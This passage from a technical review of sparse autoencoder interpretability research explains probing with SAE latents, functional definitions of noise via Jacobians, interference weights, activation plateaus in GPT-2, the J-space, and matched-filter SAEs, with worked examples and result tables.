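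### Why few or wrong labels should favour a sparse code

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations. If an SAE has separated signal from noise, a probe should work better on the SAE's latents than on raw activations. The latents are computed from the activations, so the SAE can only make the relevant information easier to find, not add to it. This should help most when there are few labelled examples or many of the labels are wrong.

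The size of the advantage is easy to estimate in the running example. Suppose the property is a feature of strength 1, and everything else in the activation has a squared length of V = 119, from 19 other features and an isotropic background of 100. A basic probe on raw activations takes n examples with the feature and n without, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction. Each average contains leftover activity of squared length V/n, which tilts the probe away from the feature. With a threshold halfway between the two classes, the error rate is

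Φ(−½ / √((V/d)(1 + 2V/n))),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

A probe on a sparse code has an easier task if one latent already has the right direction, because it only needs to identify that latent among 16,384. Ten examples of each class are enough, since the difference between class averages is then about 1 for the right latent and at most about 0.45 for any other.

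Wrong labels shrink the difference between the class averages. If a share ρ of the labels in each class is wrong, n examples are equivalent to n(1 − 2ρ)² correctly labeled ones. For example, if 30 percent of the labels are wrong, 100 examples are equivalent to 16 correctly labeled ones.

| Examples per class | Errors, raw activations | Errors, matching latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 12% | 1.4% |
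| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 100, with 30% wrong labels | 29% | 1.4% |

The latent's advantage almost disappears at a thousand examples. It also depends on the background being isotropic. If the background lies in 24 dimensions and the probe can discount them, V falls to 19, and with ten examples of each class the error rate on raw activations falls to 0.6 percent. In that case, ordinary statistical methods, such as discarding a few principal components, may remove most of the noise that an SAE could.

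The table also applies only if a matching latent exists. A "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors will misclassify them no matter how many labels are available, while a probe on raw activations keeps improving as labels are added.

### Probing in practice

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions that should suit them: scarce examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did best on some individual datasets, so the researchers tested whether adding them to a set of ordinary methods, then choosing among all the methods using held-out data, would improve results. They found no consistent gain over raw activations. SAEs also looked promising for spotting mislabelled datasets and misleading correlations, but simple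 methods without SAEs could match them.

This result is hard to reconcile with SAE latents being clean versions of the concepts people want to detect, but they could still be real features of some other kind. A concept in a dataset may correspond to many latents, to a latent that misses some instances of it, or to something in the dense background, as Deng and colleagues' experiment with exam topics suggested. The raw activations may also have been easy enough to classify without an SAE.

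Later designs have improved on older SAEs at probing. For example, the gain Deng and colleagues got by adding a dense path shows that individual latents have moved closer to familiar concepts. But to answer Kantamneni and colleagues, a new design would have to outperform good probes on raw activations when labels are few or wrong.

Bolik and colleagues compared latents with raw activations without any supervised training. They grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by similarity and checked the groups against human categories such as "bird". Groups based on shared active latents matched the human categories no better than groups based on raw activations, and often slightly worse. Within a category, neither kind of similarity reliably matched people's judgements of how typical each member is.

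A good probing score is also weak evidence, because SAEs with random parts can get one. *Sanity Checks* selected the latents that best separated each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a probe on them. The results below are for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where guessing scores 0.50.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy, best latent | Accuracy, best five latents |
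|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

A single latent that scores 0.7 on a concept is poor evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept, because a large dictionary can produce such a score by chance. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. With 20 active features and no background, that direction alone would identify the feature with about 69 percent accuracy. With an isotropic background of 100, accuracy would fall to 58 percent.

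*Sanity Checks* concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this overstates its probing results. Its main comparison picks the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In its tests across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons, even with only three seeds each. With five latents on layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE made errors on 10 percent of examples and the best random baseline on 17 percent. Training does improve the latents, but a probing score should count as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

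## Judging noise by its effect on later layers

Reconstruction error treats large activity as signal, and a probe shows only that an activation contains information. Neither shows whether the model uses that activity or information. Under a functional definition, which does depend on use, a component of an activation is noise if later layers would compute the same thing without it.

### When size and effect disagree

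Let F be everything the model does after the activation x, ending in scores for the next token. For a small change v,

F(x + v) ≈ F(x) + J(x)v,

where J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of F's derivatives at x. For a unit vector v, the length of J(x)v is the gain of that direction, the factor by which the rest of the model amplifies a small change along it.

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, and replace each component in turn with its average.

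| Direction | Standard deviation | Gain | Squared error from removal | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Faint | 0.1 | 50 | 0.01 | 25 |

An SAE that keeps only the high-variance direction has an FVU of 0.0001 and loses everything that affects the output. In a related result, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the directions selected by averaging Jacobians over many contexts may explain arbitrarily much or little of the activations' variance.

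Few loud directions have a gain of exactly zero, because even a component that no weight matrix reads lengthens the residual stream, and RMSNorm then scales down all the other components. The entropy latents in Gemma's last layers work this way. F includes the normalisation, so the Jacobian captures this effect.

### How thresholds suppress interference

Later layers can be insensitive to a component because no weight reads it or because a nonlinearity removes it. Networks with superposition need the nonlinearity because every reading of a feature contains interference from other features.

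In the earlier example, 20 of 16,384 features are active at strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions, with no background. Each false reading has a standard deviation of 0.09. A linear layer that read every feature and wrote each one along a new direction would also pass on the 16,364 false readings, whose squares add up to 142, compared with 20 for the true ones. For the next layer, this would be like a background of squared length 142, which is enough to hide the features.

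If each feature is either absent or at strength 1, two ReLU neurons per feature can prevent this. Let s be the reading and pass on

f(s) = 10·ReLU(s − 0.45) − 10·ReLU(s − 0.55).

This function is 0 for readings up to 0.45 and 1 for readings above 0.55, and it rises steeply in between. In the example, an absent feature reads above 0.45 on only about one token in 90, and active features come out at exactly 1. But the flat top would erase differences in a graded feature's strength. A single threshold preserves those differences but removes interference only from readings below it.

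A layer with fewer neurons than features can't give each feature two neurons, so features have to share neurons, which creates new interference. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues studied this problem as "computation in superposition". They built by hand a two-layer network that reconstructs noisy sparse inputs through a narrow hidden layer, accurately enough for further computation.

An informal experiment from January 2026 examined what a network learns from a task of this kind. Each input had two or three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, plus Gaussian noise, and the network had to output the clean version. The hidden units applied the function tanh(x)³, which is almost flat near zero. It turns 0.1 into 0.001 and 1.5 into 0.74, so the ratio of the strong value to the weak one rises from 15 to about 750.

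The trained weights settled on five values when the hidden layer was wider than the input. With about three times as many inputs as hidden units, the weights still formed clusters but were scattered irregularly within them. The training data were effectively unlimited, so the irregularity cannot be due to a small sample and appears to come from superposition. Training favours perpendicular directions for every pair of inputs, but a narrow layer cannot fit that many, so the network ends up in one of many irregular compromises. Physicists call this frustration, and the standard example is three magnets in a triangle that each tend to point opposite to the other two, which is impossible for all three at once. The experiment used an unusual activation function and a modified loss to keep the theory simple, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to transformers.

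### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. If one feature writes to the residual stream along yᵢ and a later one reads along rⱼ, the effective weight between them is

Uⱼᵢ = rⱼ·yᵢ.

Some of these weights do something useful, and others are nonzero only because the two directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the second kind interference weights. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, U has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, although the task only requires passing each feature to itself. Deleting the −½ weight from feature 2 to feature 1 changes nothing when only one of them is active. When both are active, it corrects the reading of feature 1 from ½ to 1.

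Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first counts as interference the difference between each weight and the ideal weight, which is what the same task would require without superposition. The second applies the functional definition of noise to connections by deleting each weight and measuring the change in the model's loss. The two definitions can disagree, for example when superposition has shrunk a useful weight.

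In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the same weights were clearly positive in two training runs, but the interference weights were unrelated. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the result looked more like a real language model. With full training, the interference weights became more structured. In a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

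Because of this overlap, researchers cannot simply discard small weights. With 2,304 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.02. If a few dozen of a feature's 16,384 weights are useful and have a value of 0.05, about 270 interference weights will be at least as large. Deleting weights one at a time would separate the useful ones from the interference, but ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections, too many to test this way. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that needed less computation, such as the average effect of a weight on its target. These worked better when the researchers judged them by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured, since missing a few unimportant weights does little harm.

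Interference weights are noise to someone who wants to know what the model has learned, but they still affect its behaviour. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that lead a model to make large mistakes. Olah and colleagues think work on alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

### Activation plateaus

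If transformers suppress interference, small random changes to an activation should barely affect the output. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in an interim research report. They changed the residual stream at the last token of a ten-token text, near the start of the model, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-token predictions. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.)

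In one experiment, rotating a real activation in a random direction without changing its length barely changed the model's predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat region is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones had no plateau around them.

The step function f would produce a plateau like this. In the example with 20 active features, rotation does not change the vector's length, so the false readings keep their standard deviation of 0.09. True readings shrink with the cosine of the angle, and the weakest of the 20 typically falls below 0.55 at about 44 degrees. The rough match with GPT-2 is a coincidence, since the thresholds in f were arbitrary, but the example shows that thresholds can produce plateaus this wide.

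The same example predicts much shorter plateaus in directions toward features or other activations. Rotating toward the direction of a single absent feature switches it on within 7 degrees. Rotating toward another activation with 20 different features starts to switch some of them on at about 16 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes toward other real activations than to random changes. But in a September 2024 edit to their report, they say that problems with the random baseline may largely explain the difference, so the prediction of shorter plateaus has little support.

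The plateaus may have other explanations. This early in the model, the residual stream contains little besides the current token's embedding, its position and the output of the first layer, so later layers may be identifying which of about 50,000 tokens is present rather than correcting the readings of many separate features. Heimersheim and Mendel also point out that the result may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations.

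Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two as the mixture changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

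In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus become flatter with every layer. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removes them, while fixing the attention outputs has little effect. Thresholds like those in f would operate in the MLPs, but no single neuron produces the plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the plateaus are much larger than polytopes, the regions within which a network of ReLUs is exactly linear, and that polytopes do not correspond to differences in meaning.

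If SAE latents were the features the model corrects, an activation built from them should also have a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested this and did not find plateaus like those around real activations. The latents may be the wrong directions. The synthetic activations may also have lacked other things GPT-2 relies on, such as the dense background or the usual combinations of features.

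### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

An SAE's errors seem to be unusually harmful, which suggests that plateaus do not absorb them. Wes Gurnee reported in March 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much, in KL divergence, as adding a random error of the same length. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, found a factor of about 3 in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

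One interpretation was that SAEs leave out something especially important. Claflin argues that they miss interactions between features. He trained another network to predict the SAE's error from its latents, which lowered the factor from 3 to 2.1, but almost all of the improvement came from the linear part of the network, which contains no interactions.

The random errors were also an easy comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to isotropic random directions than to random directions with the covariance of real activations. Suppose 20 sparse features are active and a dense background of squared length 100 lies in 24 of 2,304 dimensions. An isotropic error puts about 1 percent of its squared length into those 24 dimensions, while an error with the activations' covariance puts 83 percent there. The second error does far more damage if later layers respond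 strongly to the dense directions, as the ablations by Deng and colleagues suggest.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with an improved baseline, and the damage from SAE errors no longer looked unusual. The errors still do damage, but this result removes one reason to think that they contain something more important than other changes of the same size. It also suggests that loud directions usually affect what GPT-2 computes, so activity that is both loud and unused may be rare.

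Lee and Heimersheim also found that the latent directions of SAEs with a lower L0 affect the output more. This stronger effect does not make them better features, because an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features, as earlier examples showed, and a push along a mixed direction changes several features at once. Lee and Heimersheim did not find stronger effects from end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of the activation.

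### The averaged Jacobian and the J-space

The Jacobian could measure the effect of every direction at once, but it is different for every activation. Gurnee and colleagues average it,

J̄ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)],

where h(t) is the activation at token t in the chosen layer and h(final, t′) is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The average runs over both positions and a thousand prompts, and it gives one d × d matrix per layer.

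They use this matrix to work out which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. If u is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score a token, then J̄ᵀu is that token's J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, moving the activation along this vector raises the token's score most steeply on average.

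The J-lens vectors form a dictionary with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. They use gradient pursuit on this dictionary to find an activation's J-space component. This is the same sparse coding problem as before, but the dictionary is based on how activations affect the model's output instead of on their statistics.

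In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. They explain at most 10 percent of the activations' variance beyond what random vectors would explain, so at least 90 percent remains outside the J-space.

This small share can have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors that represent concepts, such as a particular sport, and divided each into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's squared length. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, swapped the chosen item's vector with another item's, and checked whether the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers. All the swaps had the same magnitude.

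| Vectors swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

In the middle layers, the next MLP also amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. It amplifies the directions that single neurons write to about as much as random ones.

The other 90 percent is not noise, however, because most of it still helps to produce the output. SAE latents outside the J-space mostly track syntax and other low-level information. When the J-space is suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning, and Anthropic notes in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does. The method also works only for concepts with single-token names, so some of what the model can report may lie outside the J-space. The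 J-space's small size therefore shows only how little of an activation is about words the model might say.

### Live and quiet directions

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, use the averaged Jacobian to remove part of each activation before training an SAE. They factor the matrix with a singular value decomposition,

J̄ = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the diagonal matrix Σ lists their gains in descending order, whereas PCA would rank directions by variance. On Gemma 2 2B, the top 1,536 directions are called live and the other 768 quiet, and each activation is projected onto the live ones.

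Projecting out 768 dimensions is much more drastic than removing a 24-dimensional background. If sparse features had random directions, each would lose a third of its squared length, so the projection helps only if the useful features lie mostly in the directions that remain.

Noroozi and colleagues tested probes that could use only a few coordinates. On a set of 36 classification tasks, these probes were more accurate after the projection, in both layers tested and for every number of live directions from 768 to 1,792. On the harder collection of 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, the projection made little difference in layer 12 and helped slightly in layer 20.

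### Matched filters and white noise

*Shaped SAEs* also introduces a new kind of SAE based on matched filters, which radio engineers use to detect a known signal in noise. Suppose an activation is x = ay + n, where y is a feature's direction, a is its strength and n is noise with covariance matrix C. A filter f gives the reading f·x, and the best filter maximises the ratio of signal to noise,

(f·y)² / (fᵀCf).

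The solution is f = C⁻¹y, up to scale. If the noise is white (isotropic), C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the best filter is the feature's own direction.

With other kinds of noise, the feature's direction can be a poor filter. Suppose the noise has variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the feature lies halfway between them. Reading along the feature's direction gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02. The best filter relies almost entirely on the low-variance axis and gives 0.5, about 25 times better. The dense background in a transformer has the same effect because it adds much more variance in some directions than in others. Whitening the activations first makes reading along the feature's direction optimal again.

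The matched-filter SAE (MF-SAE) applies a learned linear map that can do this. It works as follows.

1. Transform the activation into z = Wx + b.
2. Take the dot product of z with each latent's unit direction, and set negative results to zero.
3. Keep the k largest values.
4. Multiply each of these by the same unit direction, add the results, and use a second learned map to return to activation space.

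An ordinary SAE can learn separate encoder and decoder directions for each latent. The MF-SAE uses one direction for both, and encoding and decoding can differ only through the two shared maps. Without those maps, the latents performed much worse in probing.

The training loss, though, is the squared reconstruction error plus a small penalty on the latents' size. It does not require W to whiten anything, so high-variance directions still count for more than low-variance ones. Like other one-pass encoders, this one also does not remove interference between latents from its outputs.

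On the 36 classification tasks, MF-SAEs outperformed the existing SAEs that Noroozi and colleagues tested. On the 113 datasets they were only marginally better, and in layer 20 a Matryoshka SAE beat them. Training the MF-SAE on the live part of the activations helped slightly when probes could use very few latents, but not when they could use more. This is likely because removing the quiet directions frees latents for more useful features, which matters less when a probe can use many latents.

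The effect on the model's predictions is a more direct test of whether the quiet directions contain only noise. Zeroing the activation increases the cross-entropy loss, and the next table shows how much of that increase is avoided by using each replacement instead. All the SAEs have about 16,000 latents, with 40 active per token.

| Replacement for the activation | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
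| Live part, exact | 95% | 92% |
| Live part, MF-SAE reconstruction | 93% | 89% |
| Live part, MF-SAE reconstruction, plus exact quiet part | 99% | 99% |
| Whole activation, MF-SAE reconstruction | 98% | 97% |

Deleting the quiet part does more damage than replacing the whole activation with an SAE reconstruction. If the model with a zeroed activation is no better than uniform guessing, the full gap is about 10 nats, so 5 to 8 percent of it increases the loss by 0.5 to 0.8 nats and would multiply perplexity by 1.6 to 2.2. As with the dense component that Deng and colleagues removed, some of this damage may come from deleting an average value rather than from losing information. As they stand, the results do not support treating the quiet third of the dimensions as noise.

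### What an averaged Jacobian misses

Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that J̄ is an average, so a quiet direction may still matter in specific contexts. The next table compares three directions. Its last column gives the root-mean-square gain, which is the square root of the average squared effect.

| Effect in individual contexts | Gain under J̄ | Root-mean-square gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every context | 0.1 | 0.1 |
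| 10 in one context in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| +5 in half of contexts, −5 in the other half | 0 | 5 |

Under J̄, the weak but steady direction ranks first, ahead of the one with a large effect in rare contexts. The direction with the largest typical effect ranks last because its effects cancel out.

Ostrow and colleagues express the gain under the average Jacobian, J̄, as a product of three factors: the average size of a direction's effect, how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and how consistent it is across contexts. They found that J̄ can differ substantially from the Jacobians for single inputs. In four open language models, its singular values were visibly different from theirs.

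They also constructed a case where the averaged Jacobian fails completely. A hidden state has two possible values, and the model sometimes sees an observation of it. A key at the previous token determines whether the observation is correct or inverted. If correct and inverted observations are equally likely, the same change in the observation raises the probability of a given state in half of the contexts and lowers it in the other half. These effects cancel, so the ideal predictor's averaged Jacobian with respect to the observations is zero even though it uses every one of them.

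Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, and the averaged Jacobian still ranked this state below two others whose observations were inverted less often or never. But the cancellation was far from complete, perhaps because the transformers convert the observations into a form that no longer depends on the key. Larger models may behave differently from the toy models tested.

Something similar could happen with the context-binding latents described earlier. If they have no fixed meaning, pushing activations along one latent's direction might favour words about casinos in one text and words about healthcare in another. These effects would partly cancel in J̄, even though steering shows that the direction influences what the model writes.

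Averaging over later tokens also gives little weight to information that the model uses only for the next word. In the 64-token prompts that Noroozi and colleagues used, only 3 percent of the position pairs in the average compare a token with itself. Syntax often matters for the next word and then changes, so the directions that encode it may look quiet. This may be one reason deleting the quiet part damaged next-token predictions so much. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that give more weight to effects that change quickly from token to token.

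Thresholds cause a further problem for rare features. Suppose an MLP passes on a feature only when its reading exceeds 0.45. On tokens without the feature, the reading stays below the threshold and small changes have no effect, so the MLP contributes to J̄ only on the few tokens where the feature is present. A rare feature's direction therefore looks more like noise when the network is better at suppressing false readings of it. Noroozi and colleagues averaged over at most 64,000 tokens per layer, and a sample of that size has about a 6 percent chance of including a feature that occurs once per million tokens.

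Averaging J(x)ᵀJ(x) instead of J(x) would give the root-mean-square gain, so effects would not cancel. But it would still miss threshold effects, because it measures only small changes. The step function f has a derivative of zero both when a feature is absent and when it is fully present, yet removing the feature changes the output from 1 to 0. To detect this, researchers have to make changes of realistic size, such as by replacing a component with its value from another token. They also need to include texts that contain the rare features.
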